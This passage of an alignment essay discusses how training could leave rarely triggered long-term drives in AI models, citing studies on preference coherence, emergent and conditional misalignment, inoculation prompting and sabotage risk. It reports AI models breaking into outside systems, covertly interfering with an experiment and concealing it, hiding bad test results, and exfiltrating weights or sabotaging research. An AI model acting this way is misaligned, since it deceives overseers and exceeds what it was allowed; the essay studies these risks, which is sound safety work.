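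The same model's performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. Even with the useless key present, 97.2% of its moves were optimal. The model therefore mostly pursued the task goal, but it was also weakly drawn to the key, which tests on grids without keys could not have revealed. A key is normally a means to something else, and the model seems to have kept some of its attraction to keys after they stopped being useful. An assistant that kept collecting server logins it no longer needed would be a more serious case of the same thing.

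### Random errors

A model could also lack stable goals because its behaviour is partly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from consistent mistakes and how much from inconsistency. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its error comes entirely from scatter.

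They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when the team split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were more incoherent even though accuracy was similar in both halves. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend for hard questions was noisy.

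Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI systems are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, it would be harder for a model to sustain a long-term plan, which fits Carlsmith's doubts about scheming in messy systems. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

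However, a model can be perfectly coherent by this measure and still have motivations that depend on context. Suppose the coding assistant hides bad results on every large unattended project and nowhere else. If someone ran any one of those projects 30 times, the assistant would do the same thing each time, so the variance would be zero. The measure compares repeated attempts at the same task, whereas the project drive causes differences between tasks. Averaging the answers from several attempts, the usual remedy for random error, would also leave the drive in place, because it reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts but has no effect on bias.

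Hägele and colleagues limited their study to tasks with clear right answers, where they believed that training had rewarded roughly what its designers wanted. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

### Preferences that fit a single ranking

The best-known evidence for unity comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. To test whether one set of values could explain a model's choices, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the formula

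P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If a model's choices contradict each other, no set of numbers will predict them well. The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models also named their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time in answer to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

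In one experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. The researchers worked out how large the delayed sum had to be for a model to value the two equally. A hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward after n months is 1/(1 + kn), fitted GPT-4o's answers much better than an exponential one, e^(−kn). In both, k sets how fast value falls. If a reward loses half its value in the first year on both curves, after five years it keeps a sixth of its value on the hyperbolic curve but only 1/32 on the exponential one. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' answers more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues take to mean that larger models put considerable weight on the future. Larger models were also more averse to outcomes in which their own strong preferences would later reverse.

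This is weak evidence of beyond-episode goals. The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so it can't show how common stable time preferences are. The models were also choosing between hypothetical sums of money, in exchanges that ended once they gave a one-letter answer. A model could answer as a patient person would without basing any of its choices on what happens after the episode.

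Later studies have questioned how coherent these preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model's values are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply grow with scale. The test is strict, because even a fall from 50% to 48% between two neighbouring versions counts as a failure. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem: when models estimated what a person would pay for things, no single utility function could reproduce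 the estimates. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, though, not the model's own.

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may also have no effect on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of choices not used to fit them. They then had the models write competition entries, such as essays and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake, and preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since entries written with instructions to try hard beat entries written without them 76.8% of the time.

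Harmful outcomes did affect the models' work. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries from a competition with no sponsor. This looks more like a drive than the rankings do, because it changes the quality of the work. Nobody would see it in competitions where the prize is harmless.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between what models report and what they do. Five older models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, gave similar ratings when asked again, and tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. But when the prompt began with a sentence or so calling the work futile, both the ratings and the quality of the work fell. Encouragement and promised rewards raised the ratings but had mixed effects on performance, which fits Zhou and Ackerman's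 result.

None of these studies can establish that a model has the same preferences in every context. Mazeika and colleagues varied the outcomes widely but asked about nearly all of them in the same bare format. A model could rank all 500 outcomes with perfect consistency in that format and still rank them differently three weeks into a software project.

### How a model keeps track of a sub-goal

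Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for internal signs of what Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B was about to do during programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output represented the next step. They could get a correct description of the step from this output over 90% of the time, three word-pieces before the code for the step began. When they inserted the output from the same point into an unfinished program in another language, the model carried out the step there about 87% of the time.

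This is some evidence for unity, because the model represents a sub-goal in a form that works in more than one language, which is closer to Carlsmith's goal slot than to a set of separate habits. But the content of the sub-goal came from the prompt. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a limited number of layers for passing information from one word to later ones. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model therefore keeps rereading the task description, compares it with the work done so far, and chooses what remains. When they intervened partway through a step to change what the heads read from the description, the model switched to a different step.

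If this account is right, a model may hold steadily to a goal largely because the text that states the goal stays the same. That might help explain why a transcript full of drift can lead a model away from its goal. The account doesn't rule out goals that come from the weights, since the researchers always supplied the goal in the prompt. Their method used sub-goals the model was about to carry out to locate the heads, so it offers no direct way to detect a drive whose trigger is absent. Even for active sub-goals, the model didn't depend solely on the 122 heads. It could still do the next step when the researchers blocked those heads from reading the task, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250.

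### Misconduct in realistic settings

Reports of actual misconduct are evidence of how models behave on longer and less artificial tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had seen Claude Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. The incidents involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

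Anthropic attributed the behaviour to two faults. The models were reckless, in that they kept trying to solve the exercise even when this could cause harm, and they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran it from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding hours of work were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

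The assessment found no sign of coordination between agents, attempts to evade oversight, or goals beyond the assigned task. The simplest explanation is a broad drive to finish the task, which usually produces useful work but becomes dangerous when the task has no permitted solution. Unlike the project drive, this drive would be present in nearly every context but would rarely lead to harm. Anthropic thinks harmful behaviour of this kind is unlikely in ordinary use.

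Such misconduct was extremely rare overall but common in one setting. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and testing, and found no case as severe outside these seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. But in a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe, but they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

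The lack of evidence for longer-term goals in these runs is only modestly reassuring, because each run was an exercise with a definite end and might not have activated a drive like the assistant's project drive.

A drive to finish the task also can't explain everything. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated workplaces and distinguished between going along with a harmful request and acting on a motive of the model's own. In one scenario, the model was a research agent at an AI company, and its team had overruled its objection to an experiment. It thought the experiment would stop another model from saying that it withdrew its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs,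 though they often blocked or altered the experiment openly.

These models worked against the task, apparently to protect a model that would still exist after the task ended. This behavior is closer to the project drive than anything in the cybersecurity incidents. However, the scenario gave the agent a history of having already objected, so the motive may have come from that history, much as the drift in the trading simulation came from the transcript.

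The same model can also take opposite sides in different runs of one scenario. In one run of a simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors and refused only when he asked it to falsify the record of a board meeting. In another run, it found stronger evidence of the fraud and warned the investors, contrary to his instructions.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, that model also wrote that it might be in a test. When a model never interfered covertly in its 20 runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be as high as about 16%, by the method the researchers used for their error bars. The result also gives no estimate for scenarios that nobody has tried.

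## How training could leave a rarely active long-term drive in place

Reinforcement learning rewards and penalizes only what a model does during training. If the coding assistant's project drive never affects an action in training, no reward depends on it, so the training algorithm gets no signal to weaken or strengthen it. A rarely active drive may therefore survive training almost unchanged, but this doesn't explain how the drive arose.

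### Why a rare drive gets little correction

The model of weighted drives can show how weak the correction is. Suppose the assistant doesn't always take the action with the highest total score S(a, x), but takes each action with a probability proportional to e^S(a, x), so that training can compare the rewards of different actions. Suppose also that the project drive has weight θ when its trigger is present and zero otherwise. The rate at which average reward changes as θ increases, which is the gradient that training follows, is then

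gradient = f · Cov(R, u)

Here f is the share of training inputs that contain the trigger, R is the reward, and u is how strongly the drive favours the action the assistant takes. The covariance, averaged over inputs with the trigger, is positive if the actions the drive favours tend to earn more reward than the alternatives, and negative if they tend to earn less. Training raises θ in the first case and lowers it in the second, by an amount proportional to f.

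For example, suppose that on large unattended projects the assistant is equally likely to keep a server login or give it up. The drive favours keeping it by one point, and keeping it lowers the reward by one point. The covariance is then −0.25. If one training input in 10,000 is a project of this kind, the gradient is −0.000025. With the same penalty, the gradient for a drive to flatter users that is active on half of all inputs is −0.125, which is 5,000 times as strong. Many training algorithms take relatively larger steps for weights that rarely receive a signal, so the real gap would probably be smaller. If keeping the login raised the reward by one point instead, only the signs would change, so training would strengthen the project drive just as slowly.

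Training can also fail to correct the drive even when its trigger is common. If graders can't tell whether the assistant kept the login, the reward is the same either way and the covariance is zero. If hiding a bad result makes a project look successful, the covariance is positive, and every such project strengthens the drive. Developers who review their training environments may find some of these gaps. But Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

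Even a very large training run may seldom activate the project drive, because projects that last for weeks are expensive to simulate and training may include far fewer of them than ordinary use does. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that current reinforcement learning uses about a million environments and describes one run with over 100 million attempts at tasks. In a run of that size, if one attempt in 10,000 contained the drive's trigger, the drive would be active about 10,000 times. If it led the assistant to hide a bad result one time in 50, and graders caught one case in ten, training would penalize the behaviour about 20 times and miss it about 180 times. If only one attempt in ten million contained the trigger, the drive would be active about ten times, and there would be roughly an 82% chance that it never led the assistant to hide a bad result.

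A similar covariance appears in a more general result. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that when a training step changes how likely a model is to give each output, the average level of any trait in those outputs changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how much an output displays the trait and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. If no output displays the trait, s is always zero and the trait can neither rise nor fall. The researchers also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with hints, rewarding it only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked how the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed, even though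 the reward never mentioned hints.

However, the equation doesn't guarantee that training on ordinary tasks will leave the project drive alone. The network uses many of the same weights on every input, so learning to fix bugs can change how the assistant behaves on a large project. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found at OpenAI that rewarding good traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour outside the areas they trained on (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). If the assistant's drive to follow rules grew stronger everywhere, it might outweigh the project drive without weakening it. Parts of the network that training never uses may also atrophy. Redwood Research suggests this could happen to the reasoning that a schemer needs but never acts on in training. Training can therefore correct a rare drive by accident, but nobody would know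 whether it had without testing the assistant with the trigger present.

### Which motivations training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this kind of reasoning to everything that might motivate a model. It predicts that training will favour patterns of computation that cause actions which increase the patterns' own influence. A pattern's influence is how much the model's choices across many contexts would change without it.

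The essay draws causes and effects as a graph. For the coding assistant, an action affects the test results and the reward model's score. These determine the reward, which affects how much influence the pattern that produced the action has once the assistant is in use. That influence has its own consequences, such as long-term power. To predict whether training will strengthen a motivation, one finds the outcome it aims at on the graph and checks whether pursuing that outcome would also give the pattern more influence. For example, the assistant might want a high reward number in its log files. If the best way to get one is to pass the tests, training will strengthen this motivation. If the assistant can edit the log files without changing the real reward, the motivation gains no influence from doing so.

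Three families of motivation do best on this graph:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something that closely leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that influence would help them get, such as paperclips for all time.
- Mixtures of drives, which the essay calls "kludges", contain separate motivations such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, with weights that together produce the highest reward.

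Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures can behave almost identically in training, so reward can't determine which of them a developer gets. The essay gives several other factors that could affect the outcome. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer weights to represent than many separate ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward, which favours schemers. But habits that fit a particular context are faster to compute than a plan, which favours mixtures. The starting model also matters, because training can't reward what a model never tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motivations, since the reward function evaluates only those the model acts on.

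The project drive would be one motivation in a mixture, active in some contexts and not others. Such a motivation has to go along with high reward in the contexts where it is active, but not elsewhere, so many more motivations are possible. Concern for a project's long-term success could earn high reward on large projects even if it would have been a harmful distraction on bug fixes. If the drive's trigger never appeared in training, the drive wouldn't have to earn reward in any context.

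Schemers can also have goals that vary with context. The essay's example is Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, which rarely schemed but did so for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. The model may have cared about both all along. Even so, finding no scheming for animal welfare would not show that it had no long-term goals.

Developers also select for certain behavior when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. A schemer would try to pass such tests, but an assistant with the project drive would pass without hiding anything if none of them contained the trigger. Repeated retraining against the same tests could also create a new drive to behave well when tested. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in small controlled environments that models could learn to appear safe only in test-like situations,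 and that some learned shortcuts were hard to remove.

### Where a long-term drive could come from

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal. The model could acquire the goal for reasons unrelated to scheming, and might realise only later that scoring well in training would serve that goal. Or training could give the model such a goal because having one makes it try harder to score well.

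The first source is plausible because goals don't come with time limits by default, so a model trained to collect coins for ten minutes could end up wanting to collect them indefinitely. The model may also learn a limit that isn't measured in calendar time. If training limits a task to 100 clicks, the model may learn to finish within 100 clicks, which could take weeks once it works with people who are slow to reply. But training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. For example, if a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it this century, it will get a low score.

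Training could easily produce a long-term drive that is active only in certain contexts. Suppose a coding assistant trains on a few simulated projects that last several days, and earns more reward when it keeps the code easy to maintain. It might learn to care about the project's success with no time limit. Because the simulated projects end within days, training never penalizes the assistant for caring about success beyond that point. Bug fixes wouldn't teach the same concern, because the assistant can do them well without it. The assistant could develop this drive without understanding that it is in training.

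The second source requires that understanding. In Carlsmith's example, a science model is curious about whatever it can learn during the episode, and its curiosity sometimes lowers its reward. Training could correct this by making the model less curious. It could also extend the curiosity into the distant future, so that the model decides to score well now in order to learn more later. Training would have to do this through tiny changes to the weights that each increase reward. Carlsmith doubts that such a path exists in many cases, since a slightly longer horizon may not be enough to make scheming worthwhile. He compares it to slightly adjusting the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family to make him devoted to the distant future. But he doesn't rule out such a path, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are often wrong, as with the evolution of the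 eye.

A long-term goal of this second kind develops only by increasing reward in training, so it would have to be active there. It could be confined to one kind of environment if the model's other drives fell short only there, but it couldn't be confined to situations that never occur in training. The project drive is therefore less likely to come from this second source, unless training includes many large projects.

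Carlsmith also describes an intermediate case, in which a long-term curiosity drive appears among many others and leads to a little scheming. Because the scheming earns reward, training gives the drive more and more of the network's resources, so a drive that began in a few contexts would spread to others. A model might also reflect on its mix of impulses and decide that its real goal is a long-term one. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this, since many people never reflect this way and those who do often keep their short-term goals. If models do reflect, they might do so mostly during long tasks that leave room for it, and a goal that arose there might remain limited to those tasks.

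Carlsmith sees one reason for optimism about the first source, which is that developers can train against it before a model understands its situation. They can offer the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and train it not to wait. A model that already understands its situation might take the coins now to avoid being changed. But with the project drive, this training would only work during a large unattended project. During a bug fix, the assistant would take the immediate reward anyway, so there would be nothing to correct.

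### Remedies that leave misalignment behind triggers

Experiments on misaligned models show how well ordinary remedies work on behaviour that depends on context. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on examples of a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misaligned much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model that learned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment.

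The first was to mix the bad examples with good ones. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model never gave a misaligned answer. It gave one 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. None of these prompts was about recipes, so the model had linked the sea to bad conduct in general.

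The effect was larger with insecure code. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code and 10% were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With the same system prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

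The second remedy, training on good conversations after the bad examples, worked much better. After 10,000 of these conversations, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues stress that some misalignment remained, and a model that passes ordinary tests could still have it. But 0.41% is far below the 25% in the mixing experiment, even though the conversations didn't use the coding format. This counts against a strict version of the selection argument, because training without the trigger seems to have removed most of the triggered behaviour.

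The third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers add a training instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, in the hope that the model will attribute the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. The researchers tried this on 90 examples of answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. Without inoculation, models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the examples. When trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", they almost never did so if the system prompt was empty, but did so nearly 100% of the time if the instruction was present. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", triggered the behaviour in some models. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar wording triggered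 the behaviour.

Inoculation also left less misalignment behind when the training was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. After training on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the training instruction if the answers were its own, compared with 21.6% if they were another model's. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers that included the reasoning behind them, its rate was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version without reasoning. The reasoning may have helped by explaining that the wrong answers were part of a game.

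A 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues also discuss, is closer to the coding assistant's situation. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's training. The model learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned, even trying to sabotage the research project's code. Safety training with chat-style prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

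Here, training without the trigger had much less effect than in the insecure code experiment. The difference might come from the training method, the size of the models or how much agentic work differs from chat, but no experiment has tested these explanations separately. Correction can clearly spread from one context to another, but a developer can't count on it.

### Clean data that strengthens a trigger

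Good training data can also make the problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after they fine-tuned it on these lists alone. They then expanded the training data with 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned anyone else. Training longer on the original lists alone did not produce this behavior.

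The researchers found the same pattern with misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of gaming the criterion for a task, each with an inoculation prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, only slightly more than the 4.3% before fine-tuning. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest work under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt more than doubled to 15.7%, though the model had seen only a fifth as many bad examples. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. A developer who tested the effect of the bad examples alone would have concluded that they did little harm.

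Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every bad example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, such as the name Michael. The behaviour could belong to either, and it is easier for training to link it to the task, since the task is a much larger part of the input. The behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the trigger. The share of the behaviour that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

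L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 bad examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean tasks are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 0.03. The model doesn't explain everything, since very large numbers of bad examples sometimes taught the behaviour without any clean data.

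Good examples have a different effect if they contain the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept an inoculation prompt the same but replaced some of the bad answers under it with good ones. This weakened the bad behaviour under that prompt in every setup. For the coding assistant, good examples from large unattended projects should therefore help much more than good examples from bug fixes. If the assistant had learned to hide results on a few large projects, thousands of similar but smaller projects with honest reports might even make the link between large projects and hiding results clearer. Applying the findings to the coding assistant is an extrapolation, because Clarke and colleagues mostly fine-tuned two small language models on purpose-built data and didn't test reinforcement learning.

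None of these experiments shows a long-term drive arising unprompted. The researchers supplied bad examples or information about how to cheat, and they measured harmful answers, sabotage or a change of language, not whether the model's choices depended on what would happen after the episode. The experiments show that training can produce unwanted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger nobody chose, which is only part of what the project drive requires.

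### Pressure towards general drives

Training in many environments may work against narrow drives. A model with a mixture of drives may have none that fits a new environment. If it can still work out what would earn reward, reward will strengthen whatever general motivation led it to do so. *The behavioral selection model* compares this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing every sentence, because a general pattern is useful in many more places. Over 100 million attempts, a drive that helps in all of them has 10,000 times as many chances to be strengthened as one that helps in 10,000.

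*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, used a mathematical toy model to study how rare reward-seeking reasoning could come to dominate during training. The rarer the reasoning was at the start, the more varied the training had to be, but enough variety could always make up for a low starting probability. Each tenfold drop in that probability multiplied the variety required by a roughly constant factor. One reader pointed out that this result depends on whether what an AI system learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to others.

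Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general mathematical account of why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. There is some evidence of this in a real model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

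If this pressure is strong, a trained model should have fewer separate drives, and they should be active on most inputs, where developers are more likely to notice them. But a large number of environments can still reward only a few things. For example, training on a million programming environments that all use automatic tests and the same reward model could give a model one drive for each of those two sources of reward, and it would rarely need a more general one.

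The pressure also applies only in the environments used for training. A strong general drive to seek reward might outweigh the project drive on large projects, but if no training environment triggers the project drive, training can't directly remove it. A general strategy isn't necessarily safer, because scheming also works across environments.

Even a model that only wants reward could acquire a long-term goal later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a model may have no reward to seek in deployment, which could prompt it to reflect on what it wants. An ambitious goal might only need to arise this way in one copy of the model, which could then pass it to others through shared memory.

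## When a rarely active drive is enough to cause serious harm

Suppose the coding assistant's project drive is active on only one input in a million, much less often than in the earlier examples. If the assistant handles ten million interactions a day, the drive is still active about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If the activations are independent, a day without any would happen about once in 60 years.

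Developers have reported misconduct at similarly low rates. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was dishonest about its misaligned attempts to finish difficult tasks, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million completions. At ten million completions a day, there could still be up to 20 cases daily. Anthropic had no evidence that a hidden goal caused this behavior.

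However, it is hard to judge the danger from the number of activations. All ten could occur in conversations where the assistant can do no damage, or they could all occur in projects where it controls a company's servers.

### Triggers and opportunities

Let T mean that the trigger is present, and O that the input gives the assistant a real opportunity to cause serious harm. With N inputs a day, the expected number on which the drive is active and has such an opportunity is

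N · P(T) · P(O | T)

where P(O | T) is the share of triggering inputs that offer an opportunity. Suppose that 100 of the assistant's ten million daily inputs offer one, so P(O) is one in 100,000.

A drive's trigger might be unrelated to opportunities to cause serious harm. For example, a drive might be active whenever someone mentions a certain lighthouse, much like the fine-tuned model that gave bad answers when a prompt mentioned the sea. Opportunities would be as rare in lighthouse conversations as in any others, so the drive would be active during one about 0.0001 times a day, or once in 27 years.

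The project drive's trigger, by contrast, is largely that the system has great autonomy. If half of the inputs with this trigger offer an opportunity, the project drive has five opportunities a day. That is 50,000 times as many as the lighthouse drive has, even though the two drives are active equally often.

In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) thought it somewhat unlikely that the odd contexts in which the model misbehaved would also be the best opportunities for sabotage. It also expected such contexts to make the model less effective or less subtle. The worst behaviour in its tests often had a "cartoonish flavor", and in extreme cases the model added screenplay-style stage directions. In its April 2026 report, Anthropic still saw the main risk from context-dependent misalignment in contexts that both reliably trigger it and offer a good opportunity,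 a combination it called "rare, but possible".

This argument is more convincing for the lighthouse than for the project drive. A large unattended project is ordinary work, not a bizarre situation that disrupts the assistant's normal behaviour, so the assistant may be as competent there as anywhere. A drive to protect a project would also most naturally develop on projects where the assistant has some power to protect them, so there is reason to expect the drive and the power to act on it to occur together. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may be more inclined to do something harmful in situations that look like good opportunities for it. Zvi, who raised the possibility of a drive triggered by leverage, suggests that context-dependent misalignment "might even be more dangerous" than the pervasive kind.

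A model with a drive like this also doesn't have to restrain itself until an opportunity arises. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a misaligned model might have reason to hide its abilities while it waits for a chance to commit sabotage. A model that waits in this way has to restrain itself on every earlier input and could slip on any of them.

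### Harms that need one action and harms that need many

A rarely active drive can cause serious harm only if the harm doesn't require hundreds of opportunities. In the pilot report, Anthropic rated several kinds of harm by how often Claude Opus 4 would have to misbehave to cause them and how complex the hardest action would be.

| Harm | Frequency of misbehaviour needed | Complexity of the hardest action |
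|---|---|---|
| Leaking the developer's confidential information | Low | Low |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High |
| Copying model weights to an outside server and operating there | Low | High |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company | Moderate | High |
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | High | Low |

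Ten activations a day are enough to cause the harms in the first three rows, although two of those harms also require difficult work. They are far too few to cause the harm in the last row, because ten poor pieces of work among ten million would barely slow a research programme. Corrupting a later model takes more data than one transcript can produce, so Anthropic thinks a single lapse wouldn't be enough unless the model also did something like inserting malicious instructions into a widely used internal tool.

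A model can leak a document in a single transcript, even if it is unskilled and has different goals in the next one. Anthropic's main evidence about Claude Opus 4 was that the model lacked stable dangerous goals, was unreliable on long tasks and couldn't consistently hide complex work. The company concluded that this gave strong reassurance about harms that require long and reliable execution, but "less reassurance against pathways to harm that could result from one-off actions". In a small test, Opus 4 leaked nothing in 110 runs, but that is far too few to detect a drive active on one input in a million. Anthropic considered leaks the harm it was least able to rule out, but also the furthest from direct catastrophe.

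In a single session, the coding assistant could do more harm than leaking a document. Suppose it is running a project to write software for a hospital's infusion pumps, and a test shows that the pumps sometimes give a double dose. If the assistant hides the result because the hospital might cancel the project, patients could be hurt before anyone looks at the code again.

The boundary between easy and difficult harms is also uncertain. METR agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4 was low, but objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged how complex the necessary actions were, mainly for sabotaging safety research and corrupting training data. METR thought the models of the time might be capable of this kind of sabotage if a company took no precautions at all.

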